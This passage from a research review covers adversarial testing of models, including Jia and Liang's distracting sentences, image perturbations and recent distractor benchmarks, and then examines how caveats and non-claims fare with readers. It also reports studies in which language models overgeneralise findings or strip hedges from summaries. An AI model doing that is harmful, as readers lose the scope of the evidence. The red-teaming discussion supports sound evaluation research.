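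The same caution applies to the 28 failures on the rooftop. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues also used attacks built for other detectors and did not adapt them to the cars, so a more persistent attacker might do better. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also notes.

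The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, which makes reliable tests of robustness more important. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a certificate based on a weak attack may be invalid and leave users exposed.

The 2026 attacks on commercial multimodal models show that perturbed images can still change how current models describe a picture, though success varied widely. The tests did not measure whether the changed descriptions harmed anyone using a product. *Position* (2025) argues that progress has been slow even on small perturbations and that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate. The 2025 paper that counted the 50 broken defences predicts that many researchers won't have the money or the incentive to attack large language models thoroughly, so a weak defence for one of these models could go unchallenged for longer than the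 ICLR defences did.

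## A distracting sentence in reading tests and the citing of old failures

In 2017, researchers also found adversarial examples in text. Text is harder to alter unnoticeably than a photograph, because a single new word can change a paragraph's meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) avoided this problem by adding a sentence to the end of the paragraph and leaving the rest unchanged.

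### The wrong quarterback

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. According to one paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. A model answered correctly at first, but when Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in a "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

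A program drafted the distracting sentences. It swapped words in the question for opposites or for similar names and numbers, chose a false answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attack then tried up to five approved versions on the model and kept the most damaging one.

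Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models and scored their answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a distracting sentence lowered the average from 75.4 to 36.4. An approved sentence picked at random, without access to the model, still lowered it to about 47. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with the random sentence.

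The mistake is nearly the opposite of the one in the panda picture, where a network labels the altered panda a gibbon even though the two pictures look the same to a person. A reading model that answers "Jeff Dean" treats two statements as equivalent when they mean different things. Jia and Liang call the first weakness oversensitivity and the second "overstability". People can easily see the added sentence, which misleads the model because it shares words with the question. In the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's new errors.

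Because the change is visible, it is easier to check that the right answer has stayed the same. Jia and Liang read 100 of the paragraphs that had fooled one model and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as an answer.

They also retrained a model on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score under the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and a few familiar names, so the 70.4 overstated its robustness to added sentences.

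### Failures that outlive the models

Jia and Liang named every model they tested, but other researchers cited the result less carefully, according to Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems look much less capable than they are. One award-winning 2020 paper cited Jia and Liang as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar kinds of input. But all sixteen models Jia and Liang tested were older than BERT, a 2018 model that was initially trained on large amounts of general text, as nearly all its successors have been.

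The newest scores Bowman could find on the original distractors were for models from 2018 and 2019. They are shown here with Jia and Liang's results for people:

| Reader | Original paragraph | One random sentence added | Most damaging sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

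Within two years, the shortfall from a perfect score under the strongest attack had halved, from 61 points to 31. Bowman concludes that there was no reason to expect current systems to fail in the same way or to the same degree. He is right about the degree, but XLNet still lost 12 points when one random sentence was added, while people lost about 3, so the newer generation of models still had the weakness. A writer in 2020 could fairly have said that models were still easier to distract than people, if the evidence came from a 2019 model.

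Bowman shows that the mistake appears in prominent papers, but he didn't count how many citing papers make it. He presents a graph of citations from Google Scholar, quotes the 2020 paper, and says that similar statements appear in other highly cited work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review he names, correctly reports the number of models in the experiment and both average scores. But it calls the models "state-of-art" without saying when they were, even though it appeared about a year after BERT came out.

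He did make a related count, using a random sample of ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models trained on general text. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Newer models could perform much better. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with almost the same design scored 96%.

A far larger survey, Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026), suggests that the delay has continued. It used a language model to sort 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index that puts GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't say when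 they ran their tests, so this figure assumes a delay of 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that do give a date, the gap was only 3.52 points. *Frontier Lag* also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

Papers with negative conclusions did not lag further behind than those with positive ones, but the same delay makes old failures a worse guide to current models than old successes. An old model's successors would probably pass the tests it passed, but they may also pass tests it failed.

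In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) attributes part of the problem to grammar. The statement that a named model scored 68% in September 2024 will always be true, but "large language models achieve 68%" can become false without anyone noticing. In 40 studies Iacono hand-picked, the newest model was typically 281 days old at publication, and only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

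### Why understating abilities could do harm

Bowman worries first about credibility. Suppose a company screens job applications with a model that is biased against some applicants but otherwise does what the company wants. A researcher who tells the company that such models don't understand language will sound wrong, because the company can see the model working. The company then has less reason to listen when the same researcher correctly says that the model discriminates. Bowman also argues that governments and researchers can't prepare for the effects of more capable systems if they misunderstand the current ones. These are arguments, not measurements, but the first is persuasive because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

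Overstating what models can do is at least as familiar a danger as understating it. Jia and Liang ran their test because high scores on SQuAD had made models seem to read nearly as well as people. Bowman accepts that exaggeration is a problem and can lead people to use unreliable systems where mistakes do serious harm. His example is a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation, a claim that several later studies disputed.

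He proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. This takes a sentence or two and would also help reduce exaggeration, though experiments are needed to find out whether readers take notice of caveats. He applies the rule only to failures because, he argues, researchers routinely repeat successes on new models but seldom repeat failures.

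### Are newer models still distracted?

Several later studies have tried other kinds of distractor. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when the researchers added four plausible but misleading paragraphs.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on eleven sets of tasks. An irrelevant document lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest of the seven without distractors, by 9%. A distractor written to resemble the question lowered it by 38.3%. The second figure is this large partly because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary average of the same eleven results, the score falls from about 80 to 57, or 29%.

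The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With the question-like distractor, Gemini's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84 to 33 on a set of questions that require combining several documents. On those same questions, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, fell only from 77 to 72.4. So a better model isn't necessarily harder to distract. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) also found little relation between reasoning ability and robustness to noise in models that use tools.

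Irrelevant material does less damage when it doesn't look like an answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open models a four-step deduction along with unrelated rules. Most models were stable with 32 extra rules, and some made no errors with 128, though one fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

So the weakness that Jia and Liang found was still there eight years later, in models that were far better at nearly everything else. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the Gemini 4 models that Google offered by November 2026, so a paper that cited the 38.3% as a fact about today's AI would repeat the mistake Bowman described.

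### Easy questions that some model got wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does test current models, on questions chosen because earlier models had failed them. The researchers wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one model in a small panel got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question, which had to pass a similar test, and dropped questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer. This left 544 questions in 136 families of four.

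The five best of the 18 models evaluated answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score counts a family only if the model answers each of its four questions correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in a row. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Some of that drop comes from requiring all sixteen answers to be right. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than this because their errors are concentrated in a few questions. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It tends to get the same few questions wrong each time, so its failures are rarely due to chance.

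Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. But one correct answer in sixteen, spread over four different questions, is a very lenient standard, and a model could meet it while always failing one of the four. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six of its recorded tries, and lack of ability seems a good explanation for those failures.

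About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects, which has little to do with distraction. But 8% look a lot like overstability, because the model gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle whose details the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise.

People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set without calculators or other tools, after the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. The best models were therefore more accurate than people on a single try. Nobody measured how often a person would get sixteen in a row.

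### What a collection of failures can support

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* show that current models still make some elementary mistakes, and they are a good guide to what kind. They don't measure how often a model will make such mistakes in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the benchmark as a test of blind spots and not a uniform sample of everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected, so the questions weren't chosen against them. Their scores are therefore less distorted, but these newer models may share weaknesses with the panel of models used to select the questions.

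Bowman argued in 2021 that absolute scores are meaningless as measures of ability when a test is built from questions a model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 97% of 10,000 questions correctly. On a new test made up of the 300 it missed, it would score 0%, as would any other model tested only on its own mistakes. A careful person could also score 0% on a test built this way, because people disagree about the answers to some questions.

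*HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and models on questions about pictures, shows this effect. In one viewing condition, at least 85% of participants correctly answered each of 518 questions. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of these, and at least one model missed each of the other 257. A researcher could publish those 257 as easy questions that leading AI systems get wrong, and every one would be a real failure. Yet only two of the 518 were missed by nine or more of the eleven models. A researcher could also select human failures this way, since all eleven models correctly answered eighteen questions that at most half of the participants got right.

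## Whether stating what is not claimed changes what readers conclude

Kelly and colleagues wrote that their benchmark tests for blind spots and isn't a uniform sample of everyday questions. A reader who remembers this won't use the scores to estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. But many people will never see the sentence, and others may read it and make that estimate anyway. Medical researchers and psychologists have tested how well cautious wording works on readers and how much of it remains when other people report a finding.

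### Non-claims, hedges, limitations and corrections

Suppose a paper reports that adversarial examples come from useful patterns in the data. Its authors could limit what readers conclude in several ways:

| Kind of statement | Example | What a reader should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Adversarial examples may come from useful patterns." | Be less sure of the main claim |
| Limitation | "We tested two sets of photographs." | Be less sure that the claim holds elsewhere |
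| Non-claim | "We do not claim that they all do." | Accept the main claim but not extend it |
| Correction | "We were wrong to write that none are bugs." | Give up something the authors said earlier |

Hedging the main claim is right when the evidence for it is weak, but doesn't help when the evidence is good and readers are tempted to infer too much from it, as with the relabelling experiment. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) defines limitations as restrictions or flaws in a study that affect its interpretation, validity or generality, and cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers don't discuss any. Even when authors list limitations, readers have to work out which conclusions they weaken.

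Authors can use a non-claim to prevent a misreading, as Lu and colleagues did when they wrote that they weren't claiming detectors were immune to altered stop signs. They can also use one to correct a misreading, as Engstrom and colleagues did three months after their paper came out. Other non-claims mainly protect the authors, who can make a sweeping claim in the title, take it back in a footnote, and get attention for the strong claim while only having to defend the weak one. Readers usually can't tell what the authors intended, but they can check whether the non-claim agrees with the title.

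### Two trials with clinicians

In medicine, "spin" is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested its effect in a 2014 trial, described in The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. They took published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions contained spin, and rewrote them without it. One group of 150 clinicians each read an original abstract, and another 150 each read a rewritten one. All of them rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10.

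Clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment more favorably, at 3.6 on average against 2.9 for those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Those who read the spin also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, found only two that examined the effect on readers, so there is little to compare these results with.

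While Boutron's trial tested removing an overstatement, *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, including Boutron, 2014) tested adding a warning. The team took 30 abstracts of reviews that favoured a treatment and wrote a limitations section for each, typically 27 words long. Of 300 clinicians, half read an abstract with the section and half without. Their average confidence in the results, again on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it.

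That difference is not statistically significant, but the trial doesn't show that stating limitations has no effect. Yavchitz and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of one point, and the confidence interval (−0.37 to 0.74) includes the 0.71 effect that Boutron's team found for spin. The clinicians were also experienced researchers whose confidence was already below the middle of the scale.

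The wording may partly explain the weak result. In the example that Yavchitz and colleagues print, the limitations section lists small samples, a lack of blinding and two studies that closed early. The next sentence is the original conclusion, that the treatment "significantly increases" the chance of a response. Nothing in the abstract connects the two, so readers have to decide how far the flaws undermine the conclusion.

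### Caveats in news stories

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, found much clearer effects on members of the public. Participants recruited online read nine short stories, including one about testosterone and empathy, and rated how confident the researchers were from 0 to 100. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed. Others also gave a specific reason, such as the simplicity of the test. In a second experiment, some stories ended with a nonsense caveat, which used words like "one limitation" but stated no actual limitation.

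| Added text | People who rated confidence | Change in rated confidence | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General caveat | 83 | −13.6 | 0.90 |
| Specific caveat | 83 | −18.9 | 1.18 |
| Nonsense caveat | 99 | −6.3 | 0.21 |

None of the caveats had a detectable effect on how interesting other participants found the stories. A third experiment used complete press releases with their original caveats. The effect on rated confidence was smaller (d = 0.36, where d is the change relative to the spread of the scores), but there was again no loss of interest.

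Bott and colleagues find the result for nonsense caveats encouraging, because it means that a caveat can communicate caution even to people who don't understand it. But the same result is a problem for non-claims, because it suggests that readers respond partly to the word "limitation" and become less sure of the research in general. A non-claim is meant to prevent one further inference without weakening the main claim. If a reader learns that Ilyas and colleagues don't deny the existence of bugs, and then doubts that the relabelling experiment worked, that reader has drawn the wrong conclusion from the non-claim.

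These experiments can't show whether caveats block particular inferences, because participants rated the researchers' confidence and not their own beliefs. The caveats closest to statements of what is not claimed were in a fourth experiment, where 29 journalism students judged whether press releases were newsworthy. Each caveat explained that the study was correlational and so couldn't establish cause and effect, and what kind of study could. The caveats did not detectably change which releases the students chose, but nobody asked the students whether they thought one thing had caused the other.

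The first three experiments also made it hard to miss the caveat. Participants clicked through each story in blocks and answered the question immediately afterwards. The researchers discarded answers from people who failed a memory check. If only half of ordinary readers reached the end of a story, a caveat there would have about half the average effect.

### Taking back what the title says

A later correction may work less well than a caveat, because people often keep relying on information after it has been withdrawn. In one kind of experiment that Bott and colleagues review, participants read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. When asked about the cause, they typically still mentioned the cylinders. This does not show that the denial made the claim more memorable.

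Bott and colleagues offer three possible reasons why their caveats worked better. The caveats countered inferences that readers might draw rather than statements in the text. They were also part of the story, whereas retractions in the other experiments usually arrived as separate messages. Finally, participants rated the researchers' confidence, while the other experiments typically asked what had caused an event. Bott and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but if inferences are easier to counter than statements, a non-claim should work best against something the authors never said. Lu and colleagues' non-claim about detectors is an example, because they said in their title only that current attacks failed. Engstrom and colleagues had a harder task, because readers had already seen the words "not bugs" in a title, and the non-claim appeared months later in a different article.

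### What journalists pass on

Most people learn about a study from someone else's account of it, so a non-claim reaches them only if that account repeats it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this on 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They randomly assigned each release to receive suggested wording that matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, a suggested statement about cause and effect, both, or neither. One such statement, in effect a non-claim, was that an observational study "does not allow us to conclude" that wine caused the extra cancers.

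They then examined 2,257 news stories about the research. In the groups where they had suggested a statement about cause, 15% of stories contained one, compared with 10% in the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was weak because press offices rejected many of the suggestions and had already written similar statements into other releases. A statement appeared in about 40% of releases in the groups where one was suggested and 17% in the others.

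The effect looks much larger when Adams and colleagues ignore the groups and compare releases by what they actually contained. These are the figures for observational studies, where the appropriate wording was cautious:

| Part of the press release | News with the same feature when the release had it | News with it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious headline | 56% | 23% |
| Cautious main claim | 64% | 34% |
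| Statement about cause | 20% | 1% |

This comparison isn't randomised, so other differences between the releases could explain part of the result. Still, journalists almost never added a statement about cause themselves, and when the release had one, four out of five stories left it out. Cautious wording in the headline or main claim reached the news stories more often, probably because a journalist has to write a headline but can leave out a separate sentence. This is a reason to put the right scope into the main claim first and to treat a statement of what is not claimed as a supplement.

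Press officers have little evidence to support a fear that caveats will reduce a story's audience. Adams and colleagues found no evidence that cautious releases attracted less coverage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) had reached the same conclusion in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, an observational study of 996 releases.

### What researchers pass on

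Scientists also drop one another's qualifications. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also injures muscle in inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations supporting their statements. Ten of the papers had original data. The four that supported the claim received 94% of the citations to those data, and the six that weakened or refuted it received 6%.

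Greenberg also found that some later papers dropped the hedges from claims they cited. One team wrote that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited this as showing that the deposits come before other damage. Another team wrote that the deposits might have nothing to do with the death of muscle fibres, but a later paper cited that team for nearly the opposite claim, that researchers widely accepted an important role for amyloid.

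A single careless summary can affect many later papers. Greenberg counted chains of citation, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third. Three papers described a study as confirming the claim, although the study had found no amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Ten years later, 7,848 chains of support ran through those three citations. One review article with no original data was part of 63% of all the chains in the network. If such a review omits a statement of what a study does not claim, readers who rely on the review will miss it too.

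Greenberg chose this claim because it mattered to patients, so we can't tell from the network how common these distortions are. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* later applied a similar analysis to networks of 764 documents on food and 2,926 on water. Bowman's examples from machine learning, where authors cited old failures as facts about current systems, suggest the problem isn't confined to medicine.

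### What language models leave out

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, put it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that certain weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. In LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, the drug became an "effective and safe treatment option", with no mention of the doses, the time limit or the comparison.

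The table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion when the abstract didn't:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for no inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy worsened the results for three of these four models. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models with experts who summarise medical articles for other doctors. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts.

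Some of the changes they counted are mild. A summary saying that coffee "does not" increase a certain kind of heartbeat, when the original wording was "did not", would mislead few readers. They also recorded how the models stated results, not whether the summaries kept explicit statements of what a paper doesn't claim. The newest model they tested dates from early 2025, so the percentages don't describe the models people use now.

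A model that reads only the abstract can also pick up the authors' overstatement. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly authors stated their main result in each section of some 14,000 articles. In six of the eight journals, the model rated the discussion section lowest. Because it had the whole article and could identify each section, its ratings may partly reflect a general expectation that discussions are cautious. Thelwall was studying how a model would interpret the text and did not compare the ratings with human ones, so the results can't show how the same abstracts would affect people.

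Language models can also remove hedges from a paper before it is published. In a preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models carefully hedged paragraphs and asked them for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". In all 45 cases, the models strengthened the claims beyond the evidence. The paragraphs were artificial and the word "compelling" encourages exaggeration, but authors may well make such requests. Stricter instructions reduced the problem, but the models still removed some hedges.

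Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, studied 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences and found 23% less hedging in those submitted after the release of ChatGPT. They suggest that writing with language models caused the decline. But two of the conferences appear in their data only after the release, so a change in the mix of papers could explain part of it. Less hedging also isn't always worse, since hedging a well-supported claim misinforms readers too.

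### From health news to machine learning

In 2018, the machine-learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt urged authors to keep explanation separate from speculation. That separation would help with a paper like the one on the panda, which states the linear explanation more strongly in some places than in others. In 2022, Jessie Smith and colleagues proposed ways for authors to recognise and state the limitations of their work. Neither proposal ensures that authors state what they are not claiming, because they can label every speculation and list every limitation without mentioning the inference that readers are most likely to make.

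None of the trials described above tested non-claims in machine-learning papers. The findings about transmission probably carry over, since a survey of adversarial attacks can omit a sentence as easily as a newspaper can. The size of the effect on readers is harder to predict. Readers of machine-learning papers are specialists, like the clinicians whose confidence hardly changed when they read a list of limitations. But those clinicians already knew that small, unblinded studies are unreliable, whereas a machine-learning specialist may not have noticed that evidence for features isn't evidence against bugs.

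This would be fairly easy to test directly. Experimenters could show machine-learning researchers different versions of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", with a statement of what it does not claim placed in the abstract, placed in a footnote or left out. They could then ask whether the paper shows that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and whether it shows that all of them do. If the statement works, it should make readers less likely to say yes to the second question without changing their answers to the first.

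### Writing a non-claim that readers can use

Until someone runs such a test, the existing evidence suggests that authors should name the inference they want to prevent, because a vague warning can make readers doubt the whole study. They should also explain which step in the inference fails, so that readers don't have to work it out from a list of flaws. Engstrom and colleagues did this when they said what they were not claiming about datasets, pointing out that a model may never learn the fragile patterns its data contain.

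Readers who learn that a classifier labelled a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" may be tempted to conclude that a self-driving car would make the same mistake. A sentence saying that more research is needed in real conditions would do little to prevent this. The researchers could instead have written, "The classifier received signs that we had cropped by hand, so these results do not show that a car would misread them." Readers can accept that limit and still believe everything the experiment established.

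A statement of what a paper does not claim also has to appear where people will see it. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, notes that most users of the medical database PubMed look only at titles, and that only half of searches lead to a click. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* found that press officers cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared, even though journalists doubt that the public reads to the end of an article.

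The average abstract in Jang and colleagues' collection is 177 words long, and the sentence about cropped signs would take up about an eighth of it. An abstract therefore has room for one or two non-claims, which should rule out the mistaken inferences that readers are most likely to make. Nearly half of the papers also have a one-line summary, which averages 20 words. A non-claim won't fit there, so the main claim itself has to be worded with the right scope, as in "some adversarial examples are features".
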